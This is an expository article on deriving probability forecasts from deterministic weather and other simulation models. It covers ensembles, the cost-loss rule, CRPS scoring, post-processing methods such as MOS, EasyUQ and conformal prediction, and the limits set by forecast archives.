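# From a Single Simulation Run to a Probability Forecast: Deterministic Models, Perturbed Ensembles and Their Limits

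## What a single run says and what a probability forecast adds

A deterministic simulation model is a computer program that gives the same output every time it starts from the same state with the same settings. Scientists use such models to forecast the weather, river levels, the climate and the effects of solar storms near the Earth. Each run produces one description of the future from one description of the present. A probability forecast attaches a number between 0 and 1 to an event, such as frost tonight, or spreads probability over all the values that a quantity such as temperature might take. Weather centres have spent more than thirty years developing ways to turn simulations into probabilities, and most of the methods and evidence come from them.

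A weather forecast takes two steps, according to *Using our models to forecast weather* by the Met Office, the United Kingdom's national weather service. Forecasters estimate the present state of the atmosphere from observations, and a computer model then calculates how that state will change. Palmer (1999), in *Predicting uncertainty in forecasts of weather and climate*, writes the calculation as one equation, dX/dt = F(X). X lists all the numbers that describe the atmosphere in the model, such as the temperature, wind and moisture at every grid point, and F gives their rate of change. In the models of 1999, X had about ten million entries. For any starting X, the equation gives exactly one X at each later time.

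A run is one simulation carried forward from one starting state, called the initial condition. Nobody can measure the whole atmosphere, so a forecasting centre estimates its state by combining the latest observations with its own earlier short forecast. Meteorologists call this best estimate the analysis. The lead time is how far ahead a forecast is made, so a run that starts at noon on Monday gives Thursday noon's temperature at a lead time of three days.

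An ensemble is a set of runs, called members, that cover the same period but differ in starting state, model, or both. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which began ensemble prediction in 1992, runs its model 51 times for each medium-range forecast. The control run starts from the unaltered analysis, and the other 50 start from versions of it with small, deliberate changes, called perturbations.

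The control run, the ensemble's unperturbed member, is a deterministic forecast. For years ECMWF also ran a separate single forecast, HRES, on a finer grid than the ensemble. The ensemble matched that grid in June 2023, when its spacing went from 18 to 9 km, according to ECMWF's *Plans for high-resolution forecast (HRES) and ensemble forecast (ENS) control run*. An upgrade on 12 May 2026 ended the duplication, and the control run is now ECMWF's only single physics-based forecast (ECMWF, 2026). Ensembles have also moved from a supplement to the core of operational prediction at the Met Office, according to Mylne's (2025) *30 years Exploiting Ensemble Weather Forecasts at the Met Office*.

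### Where forecast error comes from

Some of the error exists before the run begins. Observations are sparse over large parts of the globe and every instrument has measurement error, so the analysis always differs somewhat from the true state. The difference tends to grow with lead time, faster on some days than on others.

The model also introduces errors. A grid with points some kilometres apart cannot represent an individual cloud, so modellers replace the cloud's effects with an approximate formula. Palmer notes that errors on these small scales can spread and disturb weather systems much larger than the grid spacing. He considers the treatment of clouds one of the main reasons to distrust climate forecasts.

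Errors can also come from outside conditions, which affect the system but are given to the model as inputs. A regional weather model needs values along its edges, and the Met Office's *Numerical weather prediction models* explains that a global model supplies them, so any error in the global run enters the regional one. A river model needs tomorrow's rainfall. A climate projection needs a path for greenhouse gases, and perhaps for volcanic eruptions, that nobody can know in advance. Researchers sometimes remove this source of error on purpose. In one set of seasonal experiments that Palmer describes, four climate models simulated the winters of 1979 to 1993 using the sea surface temperatures that had actually occurred. Such an experiment shows how well the models simulate the atmosphere when the sea temperatures are correct, but it overstates their forecasting skill, because a forecaster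 in November does not know February's sea temperatures.

ECMWF warns against treating errors in the starting state and in the model as separate amounts that can be added up. The starting state comes from an analysis partly built from an earlier run of the same model, so it already contains some of the model's errors.

### The gap between one outcome and a probability

Suppose a single run gives a minimum temperature of 1.5 °C tonight at a fruit grower's orchard, and count a minimum at or below 0 °C as frost. Read literally, the run gives frost a probability of 0 and a minimum below 2 °C a probability of 1. It gives every event a probability of 0 or 1, because the event either happens in the run or does not.

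The output doesn't indicate how far off the 1.5 °C may be. A forecast of 1.5 °C looks the same at a lead time of six hours as at ten days. Running the model again from the same state gives 1.5 °C again, because the model is deterministic. UCAR's *Ensembles Lessons*, a training course for forecasters, explains that a single deterministic forecast gives no way to assess how predictable the atmosphere is that day. Forecasters can get an incomplete idea of this, the course adds, from the agreement between successive runs or between the models of different centres, but either comparison requires more than one run.

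People often say that a deterministic model cannot give probabilities. That sentence runs together three claims, and they do not stand or fall together.

A single run does not support a useful probability. It can be read as giving each event a probability of zero or one, but runs do miss, and those probabilities would be right only if the run never did.

A single run can also support a probability when it is combined with a record of past errors. If the grower has kept the forecasts and the thermometer readings for several winters, the record shows how often frost followed a forecast near 1.5 °C. *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (Walz, Henzi and colleagues, 2022) builds full probability distributions in this way, using only pairs of model output and outcome. The archive in its main weather example holds 5,114 pairs. According to the paper, the method suits tasks that recur often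 and have short to moderate lead times, so that an archive can accumulate. There is no such archive for the climate of 2100.

The remaining claim is that a run together with perturbed companions may support a probability. If 10 of 50 members fall to 0 °C or below, the grower might take the chance of frost to be 20%. The attraction is that this figure can change with the weather of the day. Palmer calls the average error of past forecasts a crude guide for exactly this reason, since some atmospheric flows are stable and others amplify small errors quickly. The word "may" matters here, though. The members' frequencies match real frequencies only if the perturbations are about as large as the true errors and the model is good enough, and nothing in the procedure guarantees either. (What a 20% chance even means, when each member is fully determined by its starting state, is a further difficulty.)

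### What the grower should do

In the frost example, the grower must decide whether to protect the orchard tonight. Protection, such as heaters or sprinklers, costs 100, and we assume it always works. Frost in an unprotected orchard destroys fruit worth 1,000.

| | Frost | No frost |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | 100 | 100 |
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 0 |

If p is the probability of frost, doing nothing costs 1,000 × p on average, while protecting always costs 100. The grower should therefore protect whenever p is above 10%. In general, if protection costs C and prevents a loss L, the threshold is C/L. Palmer applies this cost-loss rule to salting icy roads as well as to crops. The rule assumes that the decision maker wants the lowest average expense over many nights. A grower whom one bad frost would bankrupt has reason to protect at a lower probability.

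A grower who takes the forecast of 1.5 °C literally, as a frost probability of 0, does nothing. If frost follows on 20 of every 100 nights with that forecast, doing nothing on all 100 costs 20,000, while protecting on all of them costs 10,000. If frost follows on only 5, doing nothing costs 5,000 and is the better policy. The run gives 1.5 °C in both cases, but the right action depends on how often frost follows that forecast.

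A second grower faces the same loss of 1,000 but pays 500 for protection, and so should protect only when the probability of frost is above 50%. The following comparison of three warning rules uses invented figures and assumes that frost occurs on 5% of nights in the season. A rule's hit rate is the share of frost nights preceded by a warning, and its false-alarm rate is the share of frost-free nights with a warning. The expense is the average per night.

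| Rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Expense, protection costs 100 | Expense, protection costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn rarely | 30% | 0.5% | 37 | 45 |
| Warn at moderate risk | 60% | 5% | 28 | 59 |
| Warn at slight risk | 90% | 15% | 24 | 99 |
| Never protect | – | – | 50 | 50 |
| Perfect forecast | 100% | 0% | 5 | 25 |

The grower with cheap protection does best with frequent warnings, while the other does best with rare ones and would lose money by following either of the rules that warn more often. A yes-or-no forecast applies the same rule to both growers, but a probability forecast lets each choose a threshold for acting.

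Palmer reports a comparison of this kind for real six-day forecasts from the winter of 1998–99. The event was air about 1.5 km above Europe being at least 4 °C colder than normal. He measured value as the saving over a user who knows only how common the event is, scaled so that a perfect forecast scores 1. The ECMWF ensemble had more value than its own control run, and for users whose C/L was above about 0.6 the control run had no value while the ensemble still had some. This does not settle whether users need an ensemble, because Palmer took the control run literally, as a yes-or-no forecast of the event. A user who adjusted the temperature at which to act, based on past errors, would have got more value from the same run. The comparison shows that probabilities are worth more than a literal reading of one run, but not whether probabilities from an ensemble are worth more than probabilities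 from a record of past errors.

Baquet, Halter and Conklin (1976), in *The Value of Frost Forecasting*, simulated the decisions of orchard operators and estimated that the US Weather Service's frost forecasts were worth an average of $5.39 per acre per day over the season. Perfect forecasts would have been worth $8.57, so the existing ones provided about 63% of the possible value.

### Calibration and sharpness

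The cost-loss rule depends on the quality of the probabilities used in it. If frost follows "10%" forecasts on three nights in ten, a grower who leaves the crop unprotected at 9% is making an expensive mistake. Forecasts are calibrated when events occur as often as the probabilities imply, so that over many forecasts of 10%, the event happens about one time in ten. The Met Office points out that one can judge this only over large sets of forecasts. A single frost is consistent with a forecast of 20% but refutes a forecast of 0, which is another reason not to take a single run literally.

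Ensembles can fail the test too. Palmer found that in the same winter of 1998–99, when the 50-member ECMWF ensemble gave an 80 to 90% probability of unusually warm air over Europe six days ahead, it occurred only about 72% of the time.

A calibrated forecast can still be almost useless to the grower. A forecaster who ignores today's weather and always quotes the long-run frequency of frost for the date will be calibrated. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, make this point with a forecast of Seattle's temperature on 4 July drawn from the historical record for that day. Such a forecast lacks sharpness, which is the concentration of probability on a narrow range of values. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose that forecasters should aim for the sharpest distributions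 they can produce while staying calibrated. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts and not on the outcomes, so anyone can be sharp by being overconfident. Reading a single run literally is the extreme case, because it gives a distribution of zero width.

### One scale for a number and a distribution

To find out whether adding a distribution to the run improves it, one needs a score that applies to both. The usual choice for a quantity such as temperature is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) credits to Matheson and Winkler in 1976:

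CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most x, and y is the outcome that occurred. The term 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 when y is at most x and 0 otherwise. Plotted against x, it is the curve a perfect forecast would give. The score squares the gap between the two curves at each x and integrates over all x. Lower scores are better, and the score has the same unit as the forecast quantity.

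When a single run is treated as a forecast of exactly 1.5 °C, F(x) is 0 for every x below 1.5 and 1 from there upward. If the observed temperature is −0.5 °C, the forecast and outcome curves are both 0 below −0.5 and both 1 from 1.5 upward, so those ranges add nothing to the score. Between −0.5 and 1.5 the forecast curve is still 0 while the outcome curve is already 1. The squared gap is therefore 1 over a stretch of 2 °C, and the score is 2 °C. This is the absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome, and the same argument works for any single-number forecast and any outcome.

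*LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a benchmark for general-purpose forecasting models, ranks models that give only single numbers alongside models that give probability distributions by treating each single number as a distribution of zero width.

The bare 1.5 °C can be compared with a bell curve centred on the same value, with a standard deviation of 2 °C chosen only for illustration. If the thermometer reads −0.5 °C, the bell curve scores 1.2 °C and the run scores 2 °C. If it reads exactly 1.5 °C, the bell curve scores 0.47 °C and the run scores a perfect 0. The run scores better only when it misses by less than about half a degree. Beyond that, the bell curve's advantage grows with the size of the miss.

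For an ensemble there is a more convenient form of the same score, which Gneiting and colleagues give as

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution and E denotes an average. With members at −1, 1.5 and 3 °C and an outcome of −0.5 °C, the average distance from member to outcome is 2 °C. The average distance between two draws, counting the cases where both draws pick the same member, is 1.78 °C. The score is 2 − 0.89, or 1.11 °C. For a single run the last term vanishes, and the absolute error is left.

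Gneiting and colleagues used a simulation to compare two probability forecasts. In each of 10,000 trials, they drew a number μ, representing the state of the atmosphere that day, from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. They then drew the outcome from a bell curve centred on μ, also with variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues that second curve, while the climatological forecaster does not know μ and issues the same wider curve every day. Both forecasters' 90% ranges contained the outcome about 90% of the time, so coverage alone could not distinguish them. The ideal forecaster's ranges were narrower, at 3.29 units against 4.65, and its average CRPS was lower, and therefore better, at 0.56 against 0.78.

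A forecaster who knows μ exactly but reports only that number, as a very good single run would, has an expected score of √(2/π), or 0.80, which is the average distance between a bell-curve draw and its centre. The climatological forecaster's exact expected score is also 0.80 (the simulation gave 0.78 because of sampling variation). So in this set-up, a perfect forecast of μ reported without any uncertainty scores no better than a climatological forecast that includes its uncertainty but uses no information about the day. The scores are equal only because the two variances are the same. If the day's state explained more of the outcome, the single number would beat climatology, though its expected score would still be about 41% worse than that of the full distribution.

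The CRPS is also a proper score, so forecasters get their best expected result by issuing the distribution they actually believe. Gneiting and Raftery treat this as essential, because under an improper score forecasters can do better by issuing a different distribution. *On the generation of probabilistic forecasts from deterministic models* (2018) notes that different combinations of error and width can produce the same CRPS, so the score alone does not show why a forecast did well or badly. For example, the bell curve that missed by 2 °C scored 1.2 °C, as does a single-number forecast that misses by 1.2 °C.

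## Probabilities from a single run and its past errors

The fruit grower has a run that gives 1.5 °C for tonight and a notebook of earlier forecasts with the thermometer readings that followed. The simplest way to use the notebook is to subtract each forecast from its reading and place a distribution of these errors around tonight's forecast, which forecasters call dressing the run. For many years the usual distribution has been a bell curve with the mean and variance of the past errors, according to Phipps, Heidrich and colleagues (2023), in *Creating Probabilistic Forecasts from Arbitrary Deterministic Forecasts using Conditional Invertible Neural Networks*.

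Suppose the errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 2 °C. The curve for tonight's minimum is then centred on 1.5 °C, and 0 °C lies three quarters of a standard deviation below the centre. A bell curve has 23% of its area below that point, so the chance of frost is 23%. The grower whose threshold is 10% should protect the orchard, and the one whose threshold is 50% should not. If the readings in the notebook had averaged half a degree below the forecasts, correcting for that bias would move the centre of the curve to 1.0 °C and raise the chance of frost to 31%.

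For a bell curve with centre μ and standard deviation σ, the CRPS has a closed form:

CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ], with z = (y − μ)/σ

Here y is the outcome, Φ(z) is the area of the standard bell curve below z, and φ(z) is its height there. If the temperature falls to −1 °C, z is −1.25 and the dressed run scores 1.57 °C, against 2.5 °C for the bare run. If the thermometer reads exactly 1.5 °C, the dressed run scores 0.47 °C and the bare run scores 0, as before. Over many nights the dressed run's average score would be 29% lower than the bare run's. This is the same gap as the 41% found earlier for a forecaster who reports only the centre of the curve, but measured relative to the bare run's score. Dressing lowers the average score by 29% for any unbiased forecast with bell-shaped errors of constant spread, so this figure is a useful benchmark for the experiments below.

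Errors do not always follow a bell curve. Phipps and colleagues tested dressing on electricity load, electricity prices and bicycle rentals, and a neural network that learned the shape of the distribution from the data did noticeably better.

### Model output statistics

Weather services have used a more elaborate version of the notebook for over fifty years. Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry defined model output statistics, or MOS, in 1972. MOS finds a statistical relationship, usually a linear regression, between the quantity to forecast and variables that a numerical model has predicted for the same time. *What is MOS?*, a page by the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, lists earlier observations and geographic or climatic data as further inputs. Part of the method's appeal is that it can estimate quantities the model may not produce, such as visibility and thunderstorms, from those it does. According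 to class notes from the University of Maryland, MOS is the gold standard of its kind under ideal circumstances.

The first MOS product for the whole contiguous United States, in January 1972, was a probability of precipitation, which replaced one that forecasters had made by judgement (Dallavalle 2020). To get a probability from a regression, the statistician codes each past case as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and regresses those numbers on the model output. Least squares fits an average, and the average of ones and zeros is the frequency of the event. If 23 of 100 past nights with the same forecast brought frost, the best-fitting constant for those nights is 0.23. A straight line fitted to ones and zeros can go above 1 or below 0, and forecasters set any such values to 1 or 0.

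For temperature, whose errors are close to bell-shaped, the regression supplies a whole distribution. Glahn, Peroutka and colleagues, in *MOS Uncertainty Estimates in an Ensemble Framework*, give the variance of a new prediction from one predictor as

MSE × [ 1 + 1/n + (X − X̄)² / Σ(Xᵢ − X̄)² ]

where MSE is the mean squared error of the fit, n the number of past cases, X today's model output and X̄ the average of the past outputs Xᵢ. The 1 stands for the scatter of outcomes around the line. The other two terms account for uncertainty about the line itself, which shrinks as the archive grows and widens when today's output is far from the usual values. In a large archive the MSE is close to s²(1 − r²), where s is the standard deviation of the outcomes and r their correlation with the forecast. If minimum temperatures at the orchard vary with a standard deviation of 4 °C and the run explains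 three quarters of their variance, the error has a standard deviation of 4 × √0.25, or 2 °C. As the lead time grows and r falls towards zero, the regression forecast drifts to the long-run average and its width to the long-run spread. Dressing the raw output lacks this property. At long lead times a raw run still swings from day to day as much as the weather does, and errors around it can be larger than errors around the plain average.

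Glahn and colleagues tested the method on the US global ensemble, which then had 11 members. They fitted regressions for 1,650 stations on two winter half-years, 2004–05 and 2005–06, and tested them on the following winter. One version used only the control run. On the two winters used for fitting, its cumulative probabilities were generally within 0.03 of the observed frequencies, while those from counting raw ensemble members were often off by more than 0.15. In the third winter, the control-run method slightly outperformed the methods that used all 11 members at most short lead times. It was about equal to them at 72 hours and worse after that, and by eight days its mean absolute error was up to 0.5 °F larger. The short-range result slightly overstates the value of a single run, because the control had a finer grid than the other members. The worse results at longer lead times suggest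 that the other members added information missing from one run and its past errors.

### Order without a bell curve

Rainfall is a poor fit for a bell curve, since it is often exactly zero and never less. Isotonic distributional regression avoids choosing a shape. Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting (2020), in *Isotonic Distributional Regression*, assume only that higher forecasts go with higher outcomes. Write F_x(y) for the probability that the outcome is at most y when the model output is x. The constraint is

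F_x(y) ≥ F_x′(y) for every y, whenever x ≤ x′.

For the grower, this means that the chance of frost cannot rise as the forecast temperature rises, and neither can the chance of falling below any other temperature. EasyUQ is the special case where x is a single number from a single run.

The method fits one threshold at a time. For threshold y, it codes each past case as 1 if the outcome was at most y and 0 otherwise, then finds the numbers that are closest to these codes in squared error while never increasing as the forecast rises. It does this with a procedure called pool-adjacent-violators, which goes through the cases in order of increasing forecast. Wherever a value is higher than the one before it, the procedure replaces both with their average. If that average is higher than the value before it, the procedure includes that value too and averages over all the pooled cases. The next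 table shows these steps for frost, using eight invented nights.

| Forecast (°C) | Reading (°C) | Frost (1 = yes) | Fitted chance of frost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −2.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0.6 | −0.8 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1.0 | 2.4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2.1 | 3.1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2.6 | −0.2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 3.5 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

The third night had frost although the second, with a lower forecast, did not, so the two share the value 1/2. The frost at a forecast of 2.6 °C causes more trouble. Averaged with the night before it gives 1/2, which is still higher than the 0 at 1.8 °C. Adding that night gives 1/3, which is higher than the 0 at 1.0 °C, and adding that one too gives 1/4. This is below the 1/2 of the earlier pool, and the merging stops. Tonight's forecast of 1.5 °C falls between 1.0 and 1.8, and both have the value 1/4, so the chance of frost is 25%. (Between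 two different values the method interpolates in a straight line.)

Repeating the calculation at each of the eight readings gives the full distribution for a forecast of 1.5 °C: −0.2 °C with probability 1/4, 0.5 °C with 1/4 and 2.4 °C with 1/2. Because the CRPS adds up squared gaps over all thresholds, minimizing the gap at each threshold also minimizes the average CRPS on the archive. Henzi and colleagues proved that this solution is unique, that it is also optimal for a broad class of other proper scores, and that the fitted probabilities agree with the frequencies in the archive. In the table, for example, one of the four nights with a fitted chance of 1/4 had frost.

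The fit uses only the order of the forecasts. A model that ran 5 °C too warm every night would give the same probabilities, so the method corrects bias without a separate step. Its assumption rarely holds exactly, because when two bell curves have different widths, neither gives the higher chance of exceeding every threshold. Walz and colleagues argue that this matters little if the widths are similar, since the order then reverses only far out in a tail.

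Conformal prediction would treat the same eight nights differently. In its simplest form, it takes the past errors (−1.1, 0.7, −1.4, 1.4, −1.3, 1.0, −2.8 and 0.5 °C) and assumes that tonight was equally likely to come at any point in the sequence. Tonight's error is then equally likely to take any of the nine possible places in the ranking. Frost requires an error of −1.5 °C or lower, and only one past error is that low, so the chance of frost is between 1/9 and 2/9. This guarantee does not require the errors to follow a bell curve or the archive to be a particular size, but it holds only on average over nights, so the probability may be wrong for a particular kind of night. The version that Walz and colleagues compared with EasyUQ first fits a regression line and then, in effect, adds every past error to tonight's regression forecast. Its distribution therefore moves up or down from day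 to day but keeps nearly the same shape and width.

EasyUQ's distributions can change shape, but they are lumpy. Biegert, Resin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression*, looked up the probability that each forecast had given to values at or below the outcome. For calibrated forecasts of a continuous quantity, these probabilities should spread evenly between 0 and 1. They fitted the method to three-day wind forecasts at 2,048 grid points, tested it on a separate year, and found spikes at 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4 and other simple fractions. The spikes arise because a pool of four nights can only produce multiples of 1/4, and simple fractions can come from many pool sizes. Any pool with an even number of cases, for example, can produce 1/2. The histograms that forecasters normally use to check calibration have 10 to 20 bars, too few to show the spikes.

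Smoothing the distributions removed the spikes in that test but introduced other departures from an even spread. The average CRPS was 0.4397 before smoothing and 0.4395 after, so the flaw is negligible by that score. A user who needs an exact probability for one threshold still has some reason to smooth. How to smooth while keeping the forecasts calibrated remains an open problem.

### How close a dressed run comes to an ensemble

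Walz and colleagues compared dressed single runs with ECMWF's 51-member ensemble, whose frequencies they used without correction. The single runs were ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts (HRES) of the temperature about 1.5 km up (at a pressure of 850 hPa), issued twice a day, on a coarse global grid of 32 × 64 points. At each point, the team fitted EasyUQ and conformal prediction to pairs of forecasts and outcomes from 2010 to 2016, then scored the results on almost three million forecast cases from 2017 and 2018.

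| Mean CRPS, temperature (°C) | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| HRES, bare run | 0.998 | 1.543 |
| HRES with conformal prediction | 0.731 | 1.123 |
| HRES with EasyUQ | 0.736 | 1.122 |
| 51-member ensemble | 0.696 | 0.998 |

At three days the ensemble is 0.302 better than the bare run, and EasyUQ recovers 0.262 of that improvement, or about 87%. At five days the ensemble is 0.545 better, and EasyUQ recovers 0.421, or about 77%. An ensemble typically needs 10 to 15 times the computing power of a single run, even on a coarser grid, while dressing the single run takes almost no extra computing power.

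EasyUQ cut the score of the bare run by 26% at three days and 27% at five, close to the 29% that a bell curve of constant width would give under ideal conditions. Conformal prediction, whose width is nearly constant, did as well as EasyUQ. For temperature, then, most of the benefit comes from allowing for a typical amount of error. The dressed run still scored 6% worse than the ensemble at three days and 12% worse at five, so the ensemble's added benefit grew with lead time.

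The methods differ more clearly for rainfall. Walz and colleagues used daily totals at Frankfurt airport, fitting the methods on data from 2007 to 2014 and testing them on data from 2015 and 2016.

| Mean CRPS, rainfall (mm) | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES, bare run | 1.125 | 1.294 | 1.412 | 1.478 | 1.686 |
| HRES with conformal prediction, cut off at zero | 0.850 | 0.925 | 1.031 | 1.050 | 1.100 |
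| HRES with EasyUQ | 0.732 | 0.803 | 0.876 | 0.945 | 1.001 |
| 51-member ensemble | 0.752 | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.918 | 0.981 |

Conformal prediction works poorly for rainfall. It moves one fixed distribution up and down, which puts some probability on negative rain. Even after Walz and colleagues reassigned that probability to zero rainfall, the method performed much worse than EasyUQ. EasyUQ assigns probability only to amounts that occurred in the archive, so it handles dry days without special treatment.

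The dressed run also beat the ensemble at one and two days. Walz and colleagues attribute this largely to how the test compares the two. Each ensemble member predicts rainfall for a whole grid square, but the forecasts are scored against a single gauge at the airport. EasyUQ used its archive to correct for this difference, while the raw ensemble was left uncorrected. Statistical correction of the ensemble would remove most of this disadvantage. The result also comes from one station over two years, with margins of 0.020 and 0.044 mm. It is good evidence against using a raw ensemble as the standard for local forecasts, but it only weakly supports replacing an ensemble with one run.

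Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, turned the method into a way to evaluate forecasts. Their measure, the potential CRPS, is the average CRPS of EasyUQ when it is fitted to the same forecasts and outcomes that are being evaluated. It is meant to compare physics-based models fairly with machine-learned ones, which developers often train to have a small squared error and which therefore have an advantage when they are evaluated by squared error. In a simulation, they made four forecasts from the same information, for example by reporting the average outcome or the value that the outcome stays below 90% of the time. The root mean squared error ranged from 7.58 to 12.46, while the potential CRPS was 3.52 for all four.

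They then compared HRES's potential CRPS with the actual CRPS of the operational ECMWF ensemble for pressure, temperature and wind near the surface in 2020. The two agreed closely from one grid point to the next. The potential CRPS was slightly better than the ensemble's score at one day and worse at seven and ten days. Gneiting and colleagues had expected this pattern. Fitting to the test data artificially improves the dressed run's score at every lead time, but the ensemble also has information about the coming weather regime that the single run lacks, and this matters more at longer lead times.

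The closeness is limited evidence of how dressing would perform in real use. Nobody could have issued those dressed forecasts in 2020, because the fit used outcomes that had not yet happened. The experiment with separate fitting and testing years better shows what a forecaster would get, and in it the dressed run was already behind at three days.

### Analogues and other ways to vary the width

With plain dressing, a forecast of 1.5 °C gets the same distribution every time. An analogue method instead searches the archive for past occasions that resemble today and uses only what happened then. In *Post-processing Probabilistic Forecasts of the Solar Wind by Data Mining Similar Scenarios*, da Silva, Parlikar and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to the speed of the solar wind, the stream of particles from the Sun that can set off magnetic storms on Earth. They started with a deterministic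 model that gives one speed for each time.

Running that model over the years 2010 to 2020, about one solar cycle, produced some 16,000 forecasts for each lead time from one to seven days. The method copies how a forecaster at the US Space Weather Prediction Center would use the model, by looking at how well it has been doing lately and at what it predicts next. It describes each forecast by the last 12 hours of observations, the model's output for the same 12 hours, and the model's predictions up to the target time. For a new forecast, it finds the 275 most similar ones, gives the closest the most weight, adds their errors to the new forecast, and fits a bell curve that may lean to one side to the results.

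Ranges meant to contain half of the observations contained between 50.0% and 50.6% of them, depending on the lead time. Ranges meant to contain 75% did nearly as well, with the worst result, 72.8%, at seven days. The ranges widened when a fast stream was about to run into a slower one, which these models have difficulty timing. Using the mean of the distribution as a single forecast reduced the root mean squared error at three days from 103 to 87 km/s.

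As a baseline, da Silva and colleagues used a bell curve of constant width around the raw model output. Averaged over all possible ranges, its coverage three days ahead was off by about 4 percentage points, against 0.6 for the analogues. Some of that difference probably arose because the analogue method removed the model's bias and the baseline did not, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of removing bias from the effect of varying the width. The team also chose the number of analogues by how well coverage came out on the same eleven years, and let the search use occasions later than the forecast if they were more than one solar rotation (27 days) away. A test on years not used in the search or the tuning would be more demanding.

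*On the generation of probabilistic forecasts from deterministic models* describes another way to get a changing width. A neural network takes the inputs of the deterministic model and predicts the standard deviation of a bell curve centred on the model's output. For an error of a given size, the CRPS is lowest when the standard deviation is about 1.2 times that error. A network that achieved this every time would put every outcome 0.83 standard deviations from the centre, whereas outcomes should fall at varying distances if the bell curves are calibrated. The training therefore also penalises departures from calibration.

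Both methods can identify situations in which the model has done badly before, if the archive contains enough of them, but they don't calculate how much a small error in today's starting state would change the forecast. This separate information, called flow-dependent uncertainty, comes only from further runs.

### Lagged ensembles

A centre that starts a new run every 12 hours has several forecasts for the same night by the time that night arrives. A lagged ensemble treats these forecasts as its members. If the last four runs gave the grower 1.5, 0.4, 2.1 and −0.6 °C, one of the four has frost, and the grower could estimate the chance of frost at 25%. This method needs no extra computing and, unlike the methods above, no archive.

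A lagged ensemble is not guaranteed to be calibrated either. It has few members, and they are not equally good because errors in the older runs have had longer to grow. Each analysis also builds partly on the previous run, so an error can pass from one start to the next, and four runs that share an error will agree with one another. The spread depends on how much successive runs happen to differ, so forecasters cannot set it to match the size of the real error.

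Researchers have also used lagged ensembles after the fact to compare models. These can include runs that started later than the forecast under study, which a forecaster working in real time would not have. Brenowitz and colleagues used this approach in 2025 in place of a full ensemble. Gneiting and colleagues point out that the lagged ensemble scored decidedly better than the real ECMWF ensemble, arguably because some members had a shorter lead time. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related shortcut that uses the forecasts at neighbouring grid points as members. This can help with rain showers, which a model may place a few kilometres off.

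### What the archive has to provide

All the dressing methods assume that tonight's error will behave like the errors in the archive, so the archive must hold enough similar cases. If the grower's notebook has 20 nights with a forecast near 1.5 °C and the true chance of frost is 23%, the observed frequency of frost will typically be off by about 9 percentage points by chance. With 500 such nights, it would be off by about 2 points. Regression and isotonic regression make better use of a short archive because they also draw on nights with other forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues obtained meaningful results from about 730 pairs at each grid point.

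Extremes remain a problem with an archive of any realistic length. EasyUQ puts probability only on values that occurred in the archive, so it gives a record-breaking frost zero probability. It also gives any forecast colder than all earlier ones the same distribution as the coldest earlier forecast. Smoothing puts a little probability beyond the record, but without evidence for how much belongs there. Biegert, Allen and colleagues extended the potential CRPS to extreme events, including record-breaking ones, and found much the same ranking of models as for ordinary weather. But their fit also used the outcomes being tested, so the extremes were already in the archive. Although that is acceptable for ranking models, it doesn't show that a dressed run gives good probabilities for a record before it happens.

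The method also needs the model to stay much the same, but weather models change often. ECMWF updated HRES about once or twice a year. The US ensemble that Glahn and colleagues used changed its grid, its model and its way of choosing starting states during their study. Their regressions still worked in the third winter, and EasyUQ did well on seven years of HRES forecasts, so past errors can stay useful while a model improves gradually. After a large change, they can be a poor guide to the new model's errors. The remedy is to run the new version over past dates, as da Silva and colleagues did for the solar wind. Their model needed little computing time, but rerunning a global weather model takes up time that could have gone into a finer grid or more ensemble members.

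An archive of errors at one place gives probabilities for that place only. Suppose the grower has a second orchard in the next valley, also with a 23% chance of frost, and enough heaters for one. The chance that both freeze would be about 5% if the two were independent, but the separate distributions allow anything from 0 to 23%. To link the two, Walz and colleagues suggest the Schaake shuffle. The forecaster draws, say, 50 values from each distribution, picks 50 past dates, and rearranges the values so that their ranking at each place matches the ranking of the observations on those dates. If the valleys usually froze together on those dates, they will usually freeze together in the rearranged values. The shuffle reproduces the usual relationship between the valleys regardless of tonight's weather, whereas each ensemble member is a joint scenario for both valleys.

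The remaining problem is the width of the distribution. For example, nights with a forecast of 1.5 °C might be half settled, with frost 5% of the time, and half unsettled, with frost 41% of the time. The dressed run gives 23% on all of them, which is perfectly calibrated. The grower with a 10% threshold therefore protects every time, at a cost of 100 per night. Someone who could tell the two kinds apart would protect only on unsettled nights. They would lose 50 on an average settled night, which brings the overall average down to 75 per night. A calibration check on the 23% forecasts would not reveal the avoidable 25 per night, because the fault is a lack of sharpness.

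### Tasks with an archive and tasks without one

How widely these methods apply depends on the kind of forecast. Berger and Smith (2019), in *On the Statistical Formalism of Uncertainty Quantification*, call a task weather-like if people face similar decisions often, a sizeable archive of forecasts and outcomes exists, and the model stays in use for much longer than the lead time, so that new outcomes soon arrive to test it. Forecasting tonight's frost meets all of these conditions. Quality control in a factory with 128 identical machines does too, so the term is not limited to the atmosphere.

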